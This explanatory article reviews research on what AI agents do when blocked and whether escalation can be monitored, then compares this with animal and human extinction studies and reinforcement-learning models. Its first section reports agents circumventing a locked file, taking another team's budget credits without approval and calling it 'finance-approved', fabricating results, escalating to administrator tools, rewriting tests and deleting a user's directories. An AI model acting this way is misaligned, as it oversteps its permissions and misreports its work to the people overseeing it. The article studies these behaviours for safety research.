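# Do goal-directed AI agents escalate when blocked, and can escalation be monitored?

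## What counts as being blocked, and what counts as escalating?

An AI agent is a language model, or another trained policy, that acts through tools over many steps to complete a set task. People use agents to fix software, book travel and manage budgets. Sooner or later a step fails, for example because a system refuses access, a server does not answer or a file does not exist. The agent may then repeat itself, try harder, look for another way, go around a restriction, or stop and explain the problem. Researchers study these responses because some agents have reacted to obstacles by taking risks that nobody asked them to take, and because an agent's log might show the change in behaviour early enough for someone to step in. For about a century, psychologists have studied a comparable situation in animals and people called extinction, in which an action that used to bring a reward stops bringing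 it.

### The model and the software around it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with help from more than 100 independent experts, adds to this definition that an agent works with little or no human oversight. The scaffold (also called the harness) makes this possible. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the main parts of one scaffold: a fixed text that frames the task, code that passes the model's requests to the right tool, and code that extracts the final answer.

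The model and the surrounding software work in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then receives the whole history again and chooses its next action. When a tool fails, the rest of the loop stays the same. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that the failure reaches the model only as text in that history.

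How the model responds to that text depends heavily on its training. Part of that training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers score the model's attempts at many tasks and adjust its weights (the numbers that set the strength of connections in its neural network) to make rewarded behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes a set of tests.

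After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, though there are exceptions, such as the system in *SIA*, which updates both its scaffold and its weights. An agent that changes tactics after its fifth failure has therefore not normally learned in the way a laboratory rat does. The same model is responding to a longer history, and the adjustment disappears with that history unless the scaffold saves notes. The adjustment can also be counterproductive. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment on very small models in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54.

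### Five kinds of block

A block is any event that stops an agent from reaching its goal by its current approach. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the faulty code is in a file that the agent may read but not change. *Door’s Locked, Try the Window* (corresponding authors Prakrat Agrawal and Jérémy Scheurer) tested three commercial coding agents in this situation. The request did not mention the restriction, so an agent learned of it only when the system rejected its edit.

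That refusal is a denied permission. The agent can infer from it that its account may not make this change and that asking again will not help. It cannot infer the reason, because someone may have locked the file to protect it or set the permissions by mistake. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes three episodes in which a system blocked an action that the person had clearly authorised. In one, the only explanation for refusing to delete some cache folders was "blocked by policy". A denial is therefore fairly good evidence of what a system's owner wants, but the agent still needs a person to confirm it.

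A temporary tool failure, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded server, does not indicate what the agent is allowed to do, so waiting and trying again is a reasonable response. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), each retry after a timeout, a network error or a locked database had a 50% chance of success, while retries after a denied permission always failed. Outside the laboratory, an operation may have succeeded despite a timeout, so an agent that repeats a payment or a database write may carry it out twice.

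Under a written prohibition, the agent has read in its instructions or a policy document that it must not do something its tools allow. In *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), for example, a cloud budget is running short. The policy forbids taking another team's credits without the finance department's approval, but the transfer tool works without it. A written prohibition is the most direct statement of what people want, but the weakest barrier to doing otherwise. People can also mistake a written prohibition for a technical block. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* records an incident in which a coding tool listed fourteen of its user's rules against certain commands as active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the project twice.

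A missing resource, such as an absent file, an insufficient budget or a date the user forgot to give, is harder to interpret. Woo and colleagues class a missing file as an ambiguous error because the right next step could be to try another path, run another command or report to the user. The agent has to investigate before it can tell whether the problem is a typing mistake or something that really prevents it from continuing.

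Finally, a task may have no solution, often without producing an error message. In one version of the locked-file experiment, the agent may edit the program but not its test, which checks for the buggy output, so a correct repair makes the test fail. The agent has to work out from the two files that it cannot both fix the bug and pass the test honestly. *Door's Locked, Try the Window* compares this set-up with ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, in which the tests contradict the written specification and any pass means the model cheated.

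These kinds overlap. When the faulty file itself is locked, the agent is denied permission the first time it tries to edit the file, and it may later conclude that it has no legitimate way to finish the whole task.

### What the agent can do next

The same bug in the same locked file allows very different responses.

| Response | Meaning | With the locked file |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying | Making the same call again | The agent sends the same edit a second time. |
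| Intensifying | Doing more of the same: faster, longer or more forcefully | It sends the edit thirty times in quick succession. |
| Rerouting within bounds | Switching to another permitted way of reaching the goal | It writes the correction as a proposal that the file's owner can review and apply. |
| Circumventing | Rerouting in a way that defeats a restriction the agent has met or been told about | It makes the program load corrected code from a place that the lock does not cover. |
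| Stopping and reporting | Ending the attempt and explaining the obstacle | It names the locked file and the change the file needs. |
| Stopping silently | Ending without an account of the problem | It finishes with the bug in place and no mention of the lock. |
| Claiming false success | Presenting unfinished work as done | It tells the developer that it has fixed the bug, which is still there. |

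People dispute the circumvention entry because the developer did ask for a repair, and the repaired program may work perfectly. *Door's Locked, Try the Window* concedes that one can read the behaviour as following the user's instructions, but argues that a read-only file clearly signals that nobody should edit it, and that a human developer would probably stop and mention the lock. The definition in the table does not settle whether the agent is to blame. It depends only on whether the agent met a restriction and then defeated it, which an observer can check without knowing what the developer would have preferred. The agent usually cannot know that either, but it can easily ask.

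Circumvention also differs from reward hacking, which means earning the reward or passing the test without doing the task as intended. Rewriting a test so that buggy output passes is reward hacking because the bug remains, whereas bypassing a lock to make a correct repair is circumvention because the agent does the task by a route the lock was meant to close. The study reports the two separately. It also logs workarounds that the agent tried but couldn't get to work, though it excludes them from its headline rate. A measure of what an agent is inclined to do should include these failed attempts.

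Researchers disagree about what counts as stopping honestly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, so an agent that stops silently fails. Kaynar and colleagues count both an empty answer and a clear report that the data are unavailable as honest failures. The two studies' rates of "honest" outcomes therefore cannot be compared directly. When an agent stops also matters. Liu and colleagues observed agents that cancelled a flight before discovering that no suitable replacement existed. The agents accurately told the user that the rebooking had failed, but by then the traveller had no seat.

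An agent sometimes reports false success because it has not noticed the block. In a test by Kaynar and colleagues, a tool returned half the rows of a table without any error, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. Such partial results led to fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system plainly denied permission. After a denial, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure. Other false reports hide the fact that the agent has crossed a boundary. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested a model that took another team's credits without authorisation and described the move as "finance-approved". They caution that such a mismatch between report and action does not by itself establish deliberate deception.

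An agent may respond in several of these ways during a single run. For example, it may retry the edit, try to unlock the file, find a workaround and then leave the lock out of its summary. An agent may also carry on after recognising a block. In one case from *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, two models identified the same permanently corrupted data, but only one halted, while the other continued to the next tool.

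### Persistence and escalation

Persistence means continuing towards the goal after being blocked, and people often want it. Some agents persist too little. When Woo and colleagues gave six open models a temporary error with no added guidance, five retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never retried.

Escalation is a rise, after a block, in effort, resources used or the seriousness of the boundaries crossed. (In many workplaces, escalating a problem means passing it to someone more senior. That is reporting, which is close to the opposite.) Retrying a failed edit once is ordinary persistence, while retrying it thirty times is a rise in effort, though probably a harmless one. A workaround that crosses a more serious boundary may take the agent a single step, so seriousness can rise while effort falls. It therefore makes little sense to measure all escalation on one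 scale.

An agent can escalate without circumventing anything. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools for each task, three with narrow powers and three with broad ones, such as administrator access. Each tool was sufficient for the task, and the agent was free to use any of them. They then made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors that had nothing to do with privilege. The agent could retry, switch to another narrow tool, or use a broad one. They call the choice of a tool over-privileged if the agent has not yet ruled out a sufficient tool with a lower privilege level. An over-privileged choice made after a failure is premature escalation. Choosing a broad tool at the outset is also over-privileged, but it is not escalation because the agent has not yet been blocked.

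Their strict rule counts every untried narrow tool as still available, even after two others have failed in the same way and a sensible engineer might suspect that the third would too. But the comparison with the agent's behavior before the failure is essential, because without it a monitor could not distinguish a generally reckless agent from one that changes its behavior when blocked.

An agent's actions can also become more harmful when no restriction is blocking it. In another incident from *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, a command to move some folders failed, and the agent then deleted the originals. The user lost five project directories and had no backup.

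An agent that always stopped at the first obstacle would never escalate, but it would be close to useless. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark around this problem. Each of its 263 tasks comes in two versions that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline in the other. The agent scores only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random cannot exceed 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%.

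### Capability and propensity

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Two models with the same transfer tool behaved differently in a budget task that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran with the official solution blocked. GLM-5.1 covered a shortfall of 500 credits by taking them from another team, while GPT-5.5 left the task incomplete and reported the shortfall. General competence explains little of this difference, since the ten models in the study together completed 98.9% of their tasks when the official route stayed open. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) supports the distinction more generally, with tests in which systems of similar capability performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed.

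A low rate of circumvention could therefore mean that the agent tends to respect locks or that it lacks the skill to get past them. If it lacks the skill, the rate could rise as models improve, even if their propensity to circumvent locks stays the same.

Propensity is also a property of the whole agent, including its scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions are not good grounds for predicting an agent's behaviour, because the scaffold changes what the model receives and how it can act. The locked-file experiment ran each model inside its maker's own coding software, so *Door’s Locked, Try the Window* attributes its GPT-5.4 results to the model and software together and does not try to separate their effects.

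## What do animals and people do when a rewarded action stops paying?

A rat presses a lever and receives food until the experimenter disconnects the feeder. Psychologists call this procedure extinction, and they use the same word for the decline in the action that usually results. Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021), in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, give the example of a teacher who stops giving a child attention for tantrums. The teacher can start the procedure in a day, but the tantrums may take much longer to fade, and they may get worse first.

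The comparison with a blocked AI agent has limits. Most extinction experiments give the animal only one or two ways to earn a reward, and no rule forbids it from trying anything else. The experiments can therefore show whether the animal presses harder, tries something new or goes back to an old habit, but not whether it would break a rule to get what it wants.

Animals sometimes abandon an action abruptly once it is no longer rewarded, although many researchers expect them to persist for several trials and then gradually give up. In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction*, pigeons that went through extinction many times changed abruptly in 39% of sessions, meaning that in at least three of the first five trials they chose another option or did nothing. A change in the surroundings accompanied the loss of reward, and the birds apparently responded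 to that change.

### The extinction burst

The best-known side effect is the extinction burst, a temporary rise in the rate or force of an action soon after its reward stops. Some experiments show it clearly. In *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice* (2023), mice had learned to press a lever for the opioid fentanyl. When the lever stopped delivering the drug, they pressed it significantly more in the first session than they had before. By the seventh session, they pressed significantly less than in the first.

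Other experiments find little evidence of a burst. In *An experimental analysis of the extinction‐induced response burst*, Katz and Lattal (2020) put nine pigeons through at least five cycles of reward and extinction. The overall response rate rose only once, and the rate in the first minute of a session rose only some of the time. In the thesis behind this paper, *An Analysis of the Extinction-Induced Response Burst* (2018), Katz adds that bursts varied in size and frequency between birds, and within the same bird from one exposure to the next. He concludes that the burst does not appear to be a reliable effect of extinction even under the best conditions. Part of the disagreement between experiments may come from the length of the period measured, since a thirty-second burst can disappear in the average for a whole session.

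Researchers also disagree about when to expect an extinction burst, a temporary increase in responding after rewards stop. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) write in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* that bursts mostly follow training in which every response earned a reward and the rewards were generous, and that animals that often went unrewarded do not show them. But Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, cite pigeon experiments in which bursts were no more likely after training that rewarded every peck than after training that rewarded an average of one peck in five.

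Clinicians use extinction to treat behaviour such as self-injury. If a child hits himself and adults have been responding with attention, treatment may involve withholding that attention. A burst would then mean more injuries before there are fewer. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (Lerman and Iwata, 1995) analysed 113 sets of extinction data from applied research and found a burst in 24% of them. The figure was 36% when extinction was the only treatment and 12% when clinicians combined it with another procedure, such as rewarding a better way of asking.

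This comparison is between different patients, who may have differed in more than their treatment, but there is other evidence that the combination helps. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules during functional communication training* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments that varied how long people spent in the situation that provoked their destructive behaviour, such as going without something they wanted. Short exposures prevented bursts, and longer ones promoted them. A patient who can still get the reward by asking for it spends less time in that situation.

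In 1999, Lerman, Iwata and Wallace published a second review, of 41 data sets on the treatment of self-injury. According to Leaf and colleagues, 15 of 30 participants showed bursts or aggression. Briggs and colleagues, citing both reviews, report bursts in 43% of cases treated with extinction alone, and say that adding other procedures reduced the number of cases with side effects by more than half. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, call the published estimates "highly disparate". On these figures, most treatments do not produce a burst, but clinicians have good reason to prepare for one.

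### Pressing harder

An animal can also intensify its behaviour by using more force. In 1961, Holton measured how hard children aged three to eight pushed a lever. Their average force was higher in the first four trials without a reward than in the last four with one. Trotter found a similar temporary increase in rats. But Alessandri and Lattal point out that, while rewards were available, both experiments stopped measuring each push at the force needed to earn one. The measurement had no such limit during extinction, so the increase may have come from the recording method.

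They tested this again with 15 students, who pressed a sensor with their left thumb to earn points worth one euro cent each. First, each student pressed as hard as possible for 20 seconds, and 80% of their average force over the last five seconds became their personal target. One group of five then earned points for pressing at 100–125% of the target, and another for pressing at 50–65%. The third group started in the high range and worked down to the low one. After that, pressing earned no points for five minutes.

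Whether the students pressed harder after the points stopped depends on which periods are compared. Only five of the 15 ever exceeded their strongest press from the rewarded sessions (leaving out the first two minutes of the experiment), and one of those five did so near the end, which is late for a burst. But peaks were usually higher in the first minute without points than in the last minute with them.

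Even those peaks are hard to interpret. The students took a two-minute break before each session, and three of the ten whose range stayed constant tended to begin a session with a hard press even while they were earning points. A hard press at the start of extinction could therefore reflect the same tendency and not a reaction to the points stopping. Alessandri and Lattal found no systematic burst of force, and suggest that the peaks may reflect behaviour becoming more variable.

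The students' training had a clearer effect. In the first minute of extinction, those whose required force had come down in steps had a larger share of weak presses than either of the other groups. During their training, a missing point had meant that they should press more gently, and they may have interpreted it the same way when points stopped altogether. How someone reacts to a missing reward therefore seems to depend partly on what a missing reward meant in the past.

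### Trying something else

Greater variability in behavior is one of the better-supported effects of extinction. Alessandri and Lattal cite Antonitis's 1951 study of white rats during conditioning, extinction and reconditioning for the finding that the form of a response varies more once the reward stops, at least for a while. The students in their own experiment also responded with a wider range of forces during extinction than in the last two minutes of the rewarded phase.

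Animals may also switch to a different action, but Anselme and Güntürkün note that most laboratory equipment offers so few options that it can hardly detect this. The switch is easier to see in the clinic, where therapists make use of it. Anselme and Güntürkün describe young boys whose hitting no longer had its usual effect. The boys began to do other things, such as playing with toys, which adults could then reward.

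When a behaviour is no longer rewarded, an older behaviour that it replaced can return, which psychologists call resurgence. Suppose a child who used to hit people to get a tablet computer has learned to ask for it instead. If the battery runs out, asking no longer works, and the child may start hitting again. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (2026) uses the dead battery as an example of a situation that could cause this.

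Epstein reported resurgence in animals in 1983, and later experiments have reproduced it in people. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) summarises one by Ritchey and colleagues, in which adults pressed on-screen buttons for points they could exchange for money. They pressed the first button more than 100 times a minute. When it stopped earning points and a second button earned them instead, they stopped pressing the first entirely. When the second button also stopped earning points, they went back to pressing the first about 40 times a minute, although it still earned no points.

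Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues had 80 students defend a coastline in a video game by clicking on a key to shoot down planes. The first key worked for 12 trials. For the next 24, only a second key worked. The researchers then disabled the second key for some students and left it working for others. Over four test trials, students with no working key went back to the first one more than a control group did. There was no reliable increase in the first trial alone, probably because the students had to discover during that trial that the second key had stopped working.

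Briggs and colleagues looked for resurgence in the treatment of severe destructive behaviour. Their 20 patients were aged 2 to 19, and most had an intellectual disability. Therapists had taught each patient to ask for what they wanted, for example with a card, and had stopped rewarding the destructive behaviour. At first the therapists granted every request. Parents can't keep that up at home, so the therapists gradually introduced longer periods in which asking did not work.

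The destructive behaviour came back at least once in 19 of 25 treatments (76%), and in 47 of the 111 steps (42%). It subsided in every case. But trained therapists ran these sessions, and Briggs and colleagues warn that a parent might give in when the behaviour returns, which would reward it and probably keep it going.

### How the definition changes the count

The figure for resurgence is about three times the figure for extinction bursts, but the two are not directly comparable because they measure increases from very different starting points. Lerman and Iwata compared behaviour during extinction with its level before treatment, when it still earned a reward and was therefore frequent. Briggs and colleagues compared each step with the one before it, when treatment had already reduced the behaviour to a low level. They counted resurgence if the rate in any of the first three sessions of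 a new step was higher than in all of the last five sessions of the previous step. For example, a rise from 0.4 to 2.4 incidents per minute would count even if the rate before treatment had been far higher.

| What counts as an increase | Sample | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Burst: above the highest level before treatment (Lerman and Iwata) | 113 data sets | 24% |
| Resurgence: above the highest level in the previous step (Briggs and colleagues) | 111 steps | 42% |
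| The same resurgence rule, met at least once in a treatment | 25 treatments | 76% |
| Resurgence that also reached the average level before treatment | 25 treatments | 24% |

The last row comes from six treatments in which the returning behaviour was at least as frequent as its average before treatment. The match with the 1995 figure for bursts is partly a coincidence, because the burst rule is still stricter and requires behaviour to exceed its highest earlier level, not just its average. But most of the gap between 76% and 24% disappears when the comparison uses a similar starting point. The share of treatments is so much higher than the share of steps because a treatment with several steps has several chances to meet the rule.

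A rule like this also counts ordinary fluctuation as resurgence. If a new step made no difference and no two sessions had the same rate, the highest of the eight sessions would still fall among the last three 37.5% of the time, not far below the 42% that Briggs and colleagues observed. The true chance rate was probably lower, since sessions without incidents would often tie. The increases were also large. In the steps with resurgence, the highest rate rose on average from 13% of the level before treatment to 66%. Even so, a count of how often behaviour rises means little without an estimate of how often it would have risen anyway.

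Similarly, Katz and Lattal (2021), in *What is an extinction burst?*, find the usual definition of a burst, an increase in responding after extinction begins, inadequate because whether an increase appears depends on how and when researchers measure the behaviour. For example, an earlier experiment by Alessandri and Lattal measured how hard people pressed a button over the first 1, 10, 30 and 100 seconds of extinction. Whether they found an increase depended on the length of the period and on whether they used the peak or average force.

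### Aggression

When a reward stops, some people become aggressive. Briggs and colleagues report aggression in 29% of cases treated with extinction alone. An abstract reproduced on the Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, describes an adult with a developmental disability who self-injured to escape demands. The clinicians introduced extinction, withdrew it and introduced it again. Each time it began, self-injury surged and stayed high and variable for a while before settling at a low rate. Aggression, which the treatment did not target, followed a similar pattern.

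The repetition makes it likely that extinction caused the aggression in this case, but it is harder to say why. Someone who attacks a carer after a reward stops may be reacting to the loss, but may also have learned that attacking people makes them give in. In that case the aggression is closer to resurgence, or to rerouting. It is hard to separate these explanations using a clinical record that begins with treatment, because it does not cover the years when the patient might have learned the behaviour.

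### Why extinguished behaviour comes back

Extinction does not erase what an animal has learned. Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome by following the sound with meat powder. He then played the metronome without the food until they stopped salivating. After a break of minutes to hours, the sound made them salivate again, an effect called spontaneous recovery. Pavlov concluded that the dogs still remembered the connection but had learned something new that suppressed their response.

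People also return to an unrewarded action after a break. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe an earlier shooting game in which students fired more than 100 times a minute while shooting worked and fewer than 20 times a minute after a period in which it didn't. Two days later, they fired more than 40 times a minute, though the shots were still useless. In the 2026 experiment, some students waited two days before the final test, some lost their second key, and some experienced both. The two causes of relapse roughly added up. The group that experienced both clicked the old key 19.7 times a minute on average, close to the other two groups' combined rate of 21.6. The researchers note that different reward rates or a different delay might have changed the result.

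Besides the passage of time, a return to the original setting can bring the behavior back, which is called renewal. A pigeon that learned to peck a key in a box with tan walls, then stopped when the walls were green, will start again when the walls turn back to tan. A reminder of the reward can have a similar effect, called reinstatement. In *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking* (2026), rats largely stopped pressing a lever over six sessions without food. They pressed more when the lever again turned on a light that used to accompany the food, even though it still delivered no food.

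Anselme and Güntürkün explain these relapses with context. An animal's memory that an action is rewarded applies widely, but its memory that the rewards have stopped is tied to the place and time in which it learned this. The second memory therefore has less influence once the animal leaves that place or time passes. Context also matters in treating phobias, where therapists expose patients to what they fear without the harm they expect. Between roughly 19% and 62% of patients who initially benefit later relapse, in many cases because they meet the feared object somewhere unlike the place where they were treated.

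Spontaneous recovery tends to get smaller with each round of extinction, though rats have shown it even after more than a hundred rounds.

### Are these reactions useful?

Anselme and Güntürkün see extinction as a search process in which losing a reward prompts the animal to try harder, try later or try differently. Animals evolved in places where food runs out and comes back, and where a failed attempt is weak evidence about the next one. Peregrine falcons succeed in 47% of their hunts, spotted hyenas in 30% and leopards in 14–38%. A leopard that gave up hunting after a few failures would starve. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that the laboratory box is misleading because the reward there is gone for good, so every additional press wastes energy.

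They match each laboratory effect with behaviour in the wild. European badgers that do not find food quickly switch from digging slowly with one foreleg to digging faster with both, which resembles a burst. A burst may be worthwhile because a short, intense effort quickly reveals whether a place still has food, and the animal can then leave. Bumblebees and hummingbirds return to flowers they have emptied after allowing time for the nectar to refill, which resembles spontaneous recovery. Honey badgers whose search turns up nothing soon look for another kind of food, and in this way keep their intake steady through the seasons. (Animals that have learned to expect only occasional rewards also persist for longer during extinction, which makes sense where food is scarce.)

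These comparisons make the argument plausible, but they do not show that natural selection produced the laboratory behaviour for the proposed reason. Anselme and Güntürkün note that experimenters stop the reward completely and decide when the surroundings change, whereas a wild animal usually faces a gradual decline and decides for itself when to move on. The argument also only partly explains why so many animals and patients show no burst. An animal with another source of food has less reason to keep trying the first, and in laboratory experiments, providing an alternative reward abolishes the burst. This fits the lower rate of bursts in patients who received extinction together with another treatment.

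The argument also depends on how much an animal or person loses by trying again. Anselme and Güntürkün observe that a foraging animal loses little by trying again and could gain a lot. That holds for a bee revisiting a flower, but less well for a patient whose extra attempts cause injuries.

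## Would a reinforcement learner respond more before it responds less?

The simplest reinforcement learner responds less from the first missing reward onwards. It responds more at first only if something besides the loss of reward is acting on it. Psychologists disagree about what this other factor is in animals. Some say it is an emotion, others say that surprise is attractive in itself, and others say that the animal has more time to respond when it has no food to eat.

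### A learner that acts on value alone

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward an action brings, called its value. After each attempt, the learner compares the reward with the value it expected. The difference is the prediction error, or surprise, and the learner corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of it, called the learning rate:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

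In a toy case, much simpler than any real system, an action has always earned a reward of 1, so its value is 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. When the reward stops, the first failure lowers the value to 0.8, the second to 0.64 and the third to 0.51. A missing reward can only lower the value, so it never makes this learner respond more.

The learner may well try something else, though. Suppose a second action has a value of 0.5 and the learner always picks the action with the highest value. It will fail four times with the first action and then switch. Ordinary learning is therefore enough to produce rerouting after repeated failure, without frustration.

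Simulations of extinction mostly focus on the decline in responding. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), a simulated agent learned to press a lever that gave a reward half the time, then went through 750 trials in which pressing was never rewarded. The researchers measured how often it pressed at the end of those trials, which would miss a burst of pressing at the beginning. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) trained a neural network to associate a signal with an outcome. When the signal appeared without the outcome, the association quickly disappeared, and the network later relearned it faster than it had first learned it, as animals often do.

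A value can also fail to change because the learner never tests it. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) made simulated agents behave in ways that resemble psychiatric disorders, then removed the setting that caused the behaviour. Some agents kept avoiding harmless places. Their caution still earned enough reward, so they never went back and learned that those places were harmless. Similarly, a learner that has given up on a blocked route may never find out that it has reopened.

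### Frustration

The best-known explanation of the burst began as an attempt to explain why animals stop responding. In 1951, the psychologist Abram Amsel argued that an animal that has been disappointed somewhere comes to expect disappointment there and holds back. To support this, he needed a way to measure disappointment. As Amsel recalls in *The Origin of the “Frustration Effect”* (1991), he and an undergraduate, Jacqueline Roussel, timed hungry rats as they ran down one runway to a box of food, then down a second runway to another. Once the rats expected food in both boxes, the experimenters left the first box empty on a random half of the trials. The rats ran down the second runway faster after an empty box than after a full one.

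Amsel called the immediate reaction primary frustration, which energises behaviour, and the later expectation anticipatory frustration, which suppresses it. Together they predict a rise followed by a decline. Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, put the idea in terms of amount, saying that a little frustration raises motivation and a lot lowers it. They regard the evidence for this pattern as strong. Their own proposal, that high frustration fails to lower motivation in some people with addictions, has little direct evidence so far.

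The runway result may have a less emotional explanation. Animals often pause after they eat, so a rat that finds no food may set off faster only because it has nothing to pause for. *Temporal Effects of Reinforcement* (Staddon, 1970) tested this with animals that showed the reverse pattern, responding most right after a reward and then slowing down. If a missing reward energises behaviour, omitting it should still have increased responding, but responding fell. Staddon also cites an experiment by McHose and Ludvigson in which rats used to ten pellets in the first box received only two. They then ran no faster than rats that had always received two, although they had more reason to be disappointed.

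Other runway data fit the frustration explanation better. In an experiment by Wagner, rats that had sometimes found food in the first box ran faster after finding it empty than rats that had never found food there. Staddon offers several other explanations but concedes that the data do not rule out frustration.

Experiments with people come closer to a blocked agent's situation. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the reward still exists but something gets in the way, such as a button that stops working. People report more frustration than when a reward simply fails to arrive. They also press harder, and they are more motivated when they were close to the reward or had already put in a lot of effort. A second study reproduced these effects. A missing pause after eating doesn't obviously explain why closeness or past effort would matter.

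A plain value learner has nothing like this. Its designers would have to add a term that makes its actions more vigorous whenever a reward is smaller than expected. Amsel's rats ran faster towards a different box, which still held food, so frustration seems to energise whatever the animal does next. A learner with this term would likewise work harder on its next step after a failure, even if that step had nothing to do with what blocked it.

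### Surprise as a reward

Yamada, Matsui and Toda (2024) explain the burst with a model of curiosity, in which surprise is rewarding in itself. When a familiar action suddenly fails, the surprise briefly makes the action more attractive.

The toy learner can illustrate the principle, though not the details of their model. Suppose its drive to act is the action's value plus 0.5 times the size of the latest surprise. While the reward keeps arriving, there is no surprise, so the drive equals the value.

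| Failures so far | Value | Size of latest surprise | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The drive rises by 30% after the first failure, is still slightly raised after the second, and then falls below where it began, which is a burst. The first failure lowers the value by 0.2, the learning rate, and adds a bonus of 0.5, so the drive rises only if the bonus weight is larger than the learning rate. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the drive would fall at once to 0.9. A slower learner has a longer burst because its value and surprise both take longer to fade. With a learning rate of 0.05 and the original bonus weight, the drive would stay above 1 for the first eight failures.

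Training also affects whether a burst occurs. Suppose the action had been rewarded only half the time, so that its value settled at about 0.5. Every outcome would then be a surprise of about 0.5, and the learner would already be receiving a bonus of 0.25 before extinction began. The first failure during extinction would be no more surprising than earlier failures, so the bonus would stay the same while the value fell to 0.4. The drive would drop from 0.75 to 0.65, and no bonus weight could produce a burst. This agrees with Anselme and Güntürkün's view that bursts mostly follow training in which every response was rewarded, though the pigeon experiments that Alessandri and Lattal cite do not show that difference.

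Designers add a curiosity bonus to some reinforcement-learning systems to encourage exploration, and a burst of responses is a real possibility in those systems. The bonus would direct the learner's extra effort back to the action that had just failed, which frustration would not do.

### Time freed from eating

The psychologist Timothy Shahan proposed in 2022 that a theory based on the matching law may explain a burst without emotion or curiosity. The law holds that animals divide their time among activities in proportion to what each is worth. A rat that earns food by pressing a lever has to stop pressing to collect and eat it. When the food stops, the rat has that time back, and for a while pressing is still one of the most valuable things it can do, so it presses more.

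Here is another toy case. Pressing is worth 2, eating and other behaviour related to the reward are worth 1, and everything else, such as grooming, is worth 1. Pressing therefore takes up 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50%, of the rat's time. Extinction removes the eating immediately, but the rat needs time to learn that pressing has become useless. If the value of pressing has fallen only to 1.8, its share rises to 1.8/(1.8 + 1), or 64%. When its value reaches 1, the share is back to 50%, and at 0.5 it is 33%. (Shahan's own model gives pressing and eating equal value for simplicity, which would make the rise larger.)

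If another source of food keeps the rat eating, and eating is still worth 1, the share of pressing falls from 50% to 1.8/(1.8 + 1 + 1), or 47%, and there is no burst. Shahan and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2025 experiment (the abstract is on the Behaviorist Book Club website). Rats that lost their food had a strong burst. When a different response earned them one pellet, bursts were smaller and less common, and six pellets reduced them further. This could also explain why clinicians see fewer bursts when they combine extinction with another treatment.

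In a related experiment, which Behaviorist Book Club also summarises, rats earned either one pellet or six. They pressed less for six pellets, as one would expect if eating takes time, but their pressing rose more in the first minute after the food stopped. Rats that had already gone through extinction after one pellet had a smaller burst when they later lost six. The theory could explain this only after the researchers added an assumption about how animals learn that food is gone.

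The most direct test corrects for the time spent eating. Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, counted the responses of rats and pigeons that had earned food with every response. Each animal appeared to have a burst in the raw totals, but the bursts disappeared when Toler excluded responses made during time the animal would previously have spent eating. In a second experiment, bursts were most frequent when pigeons suddenly had nothing to eat and weaker when free food or an alternative response kept them eating.

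Freed time can explain extra presses, but not the harder presses in Green and colleagues' review. It also doesn't easily explain the results of *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026), a study of 20 rats that went through extinction repeatedly. The rats kept bursting in later rounds if a burst brought the food back, but the bursts gradually disappeared if it did not. When these rats learned a new response and then lost the food for it, they had no burst, although losing the food presumably freed just as much time as before. *Shaping the extinction burst* concludes that bursts are learned.

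A reinforcement learner could acquire a burst in the same way, without frustration or curiosity. The toy learner has a single value for pressing, but a more capable one can store separate values for pressing after a success and after a failure. If several quick presses after a failure have often brought the reward back, it will learn to make them.

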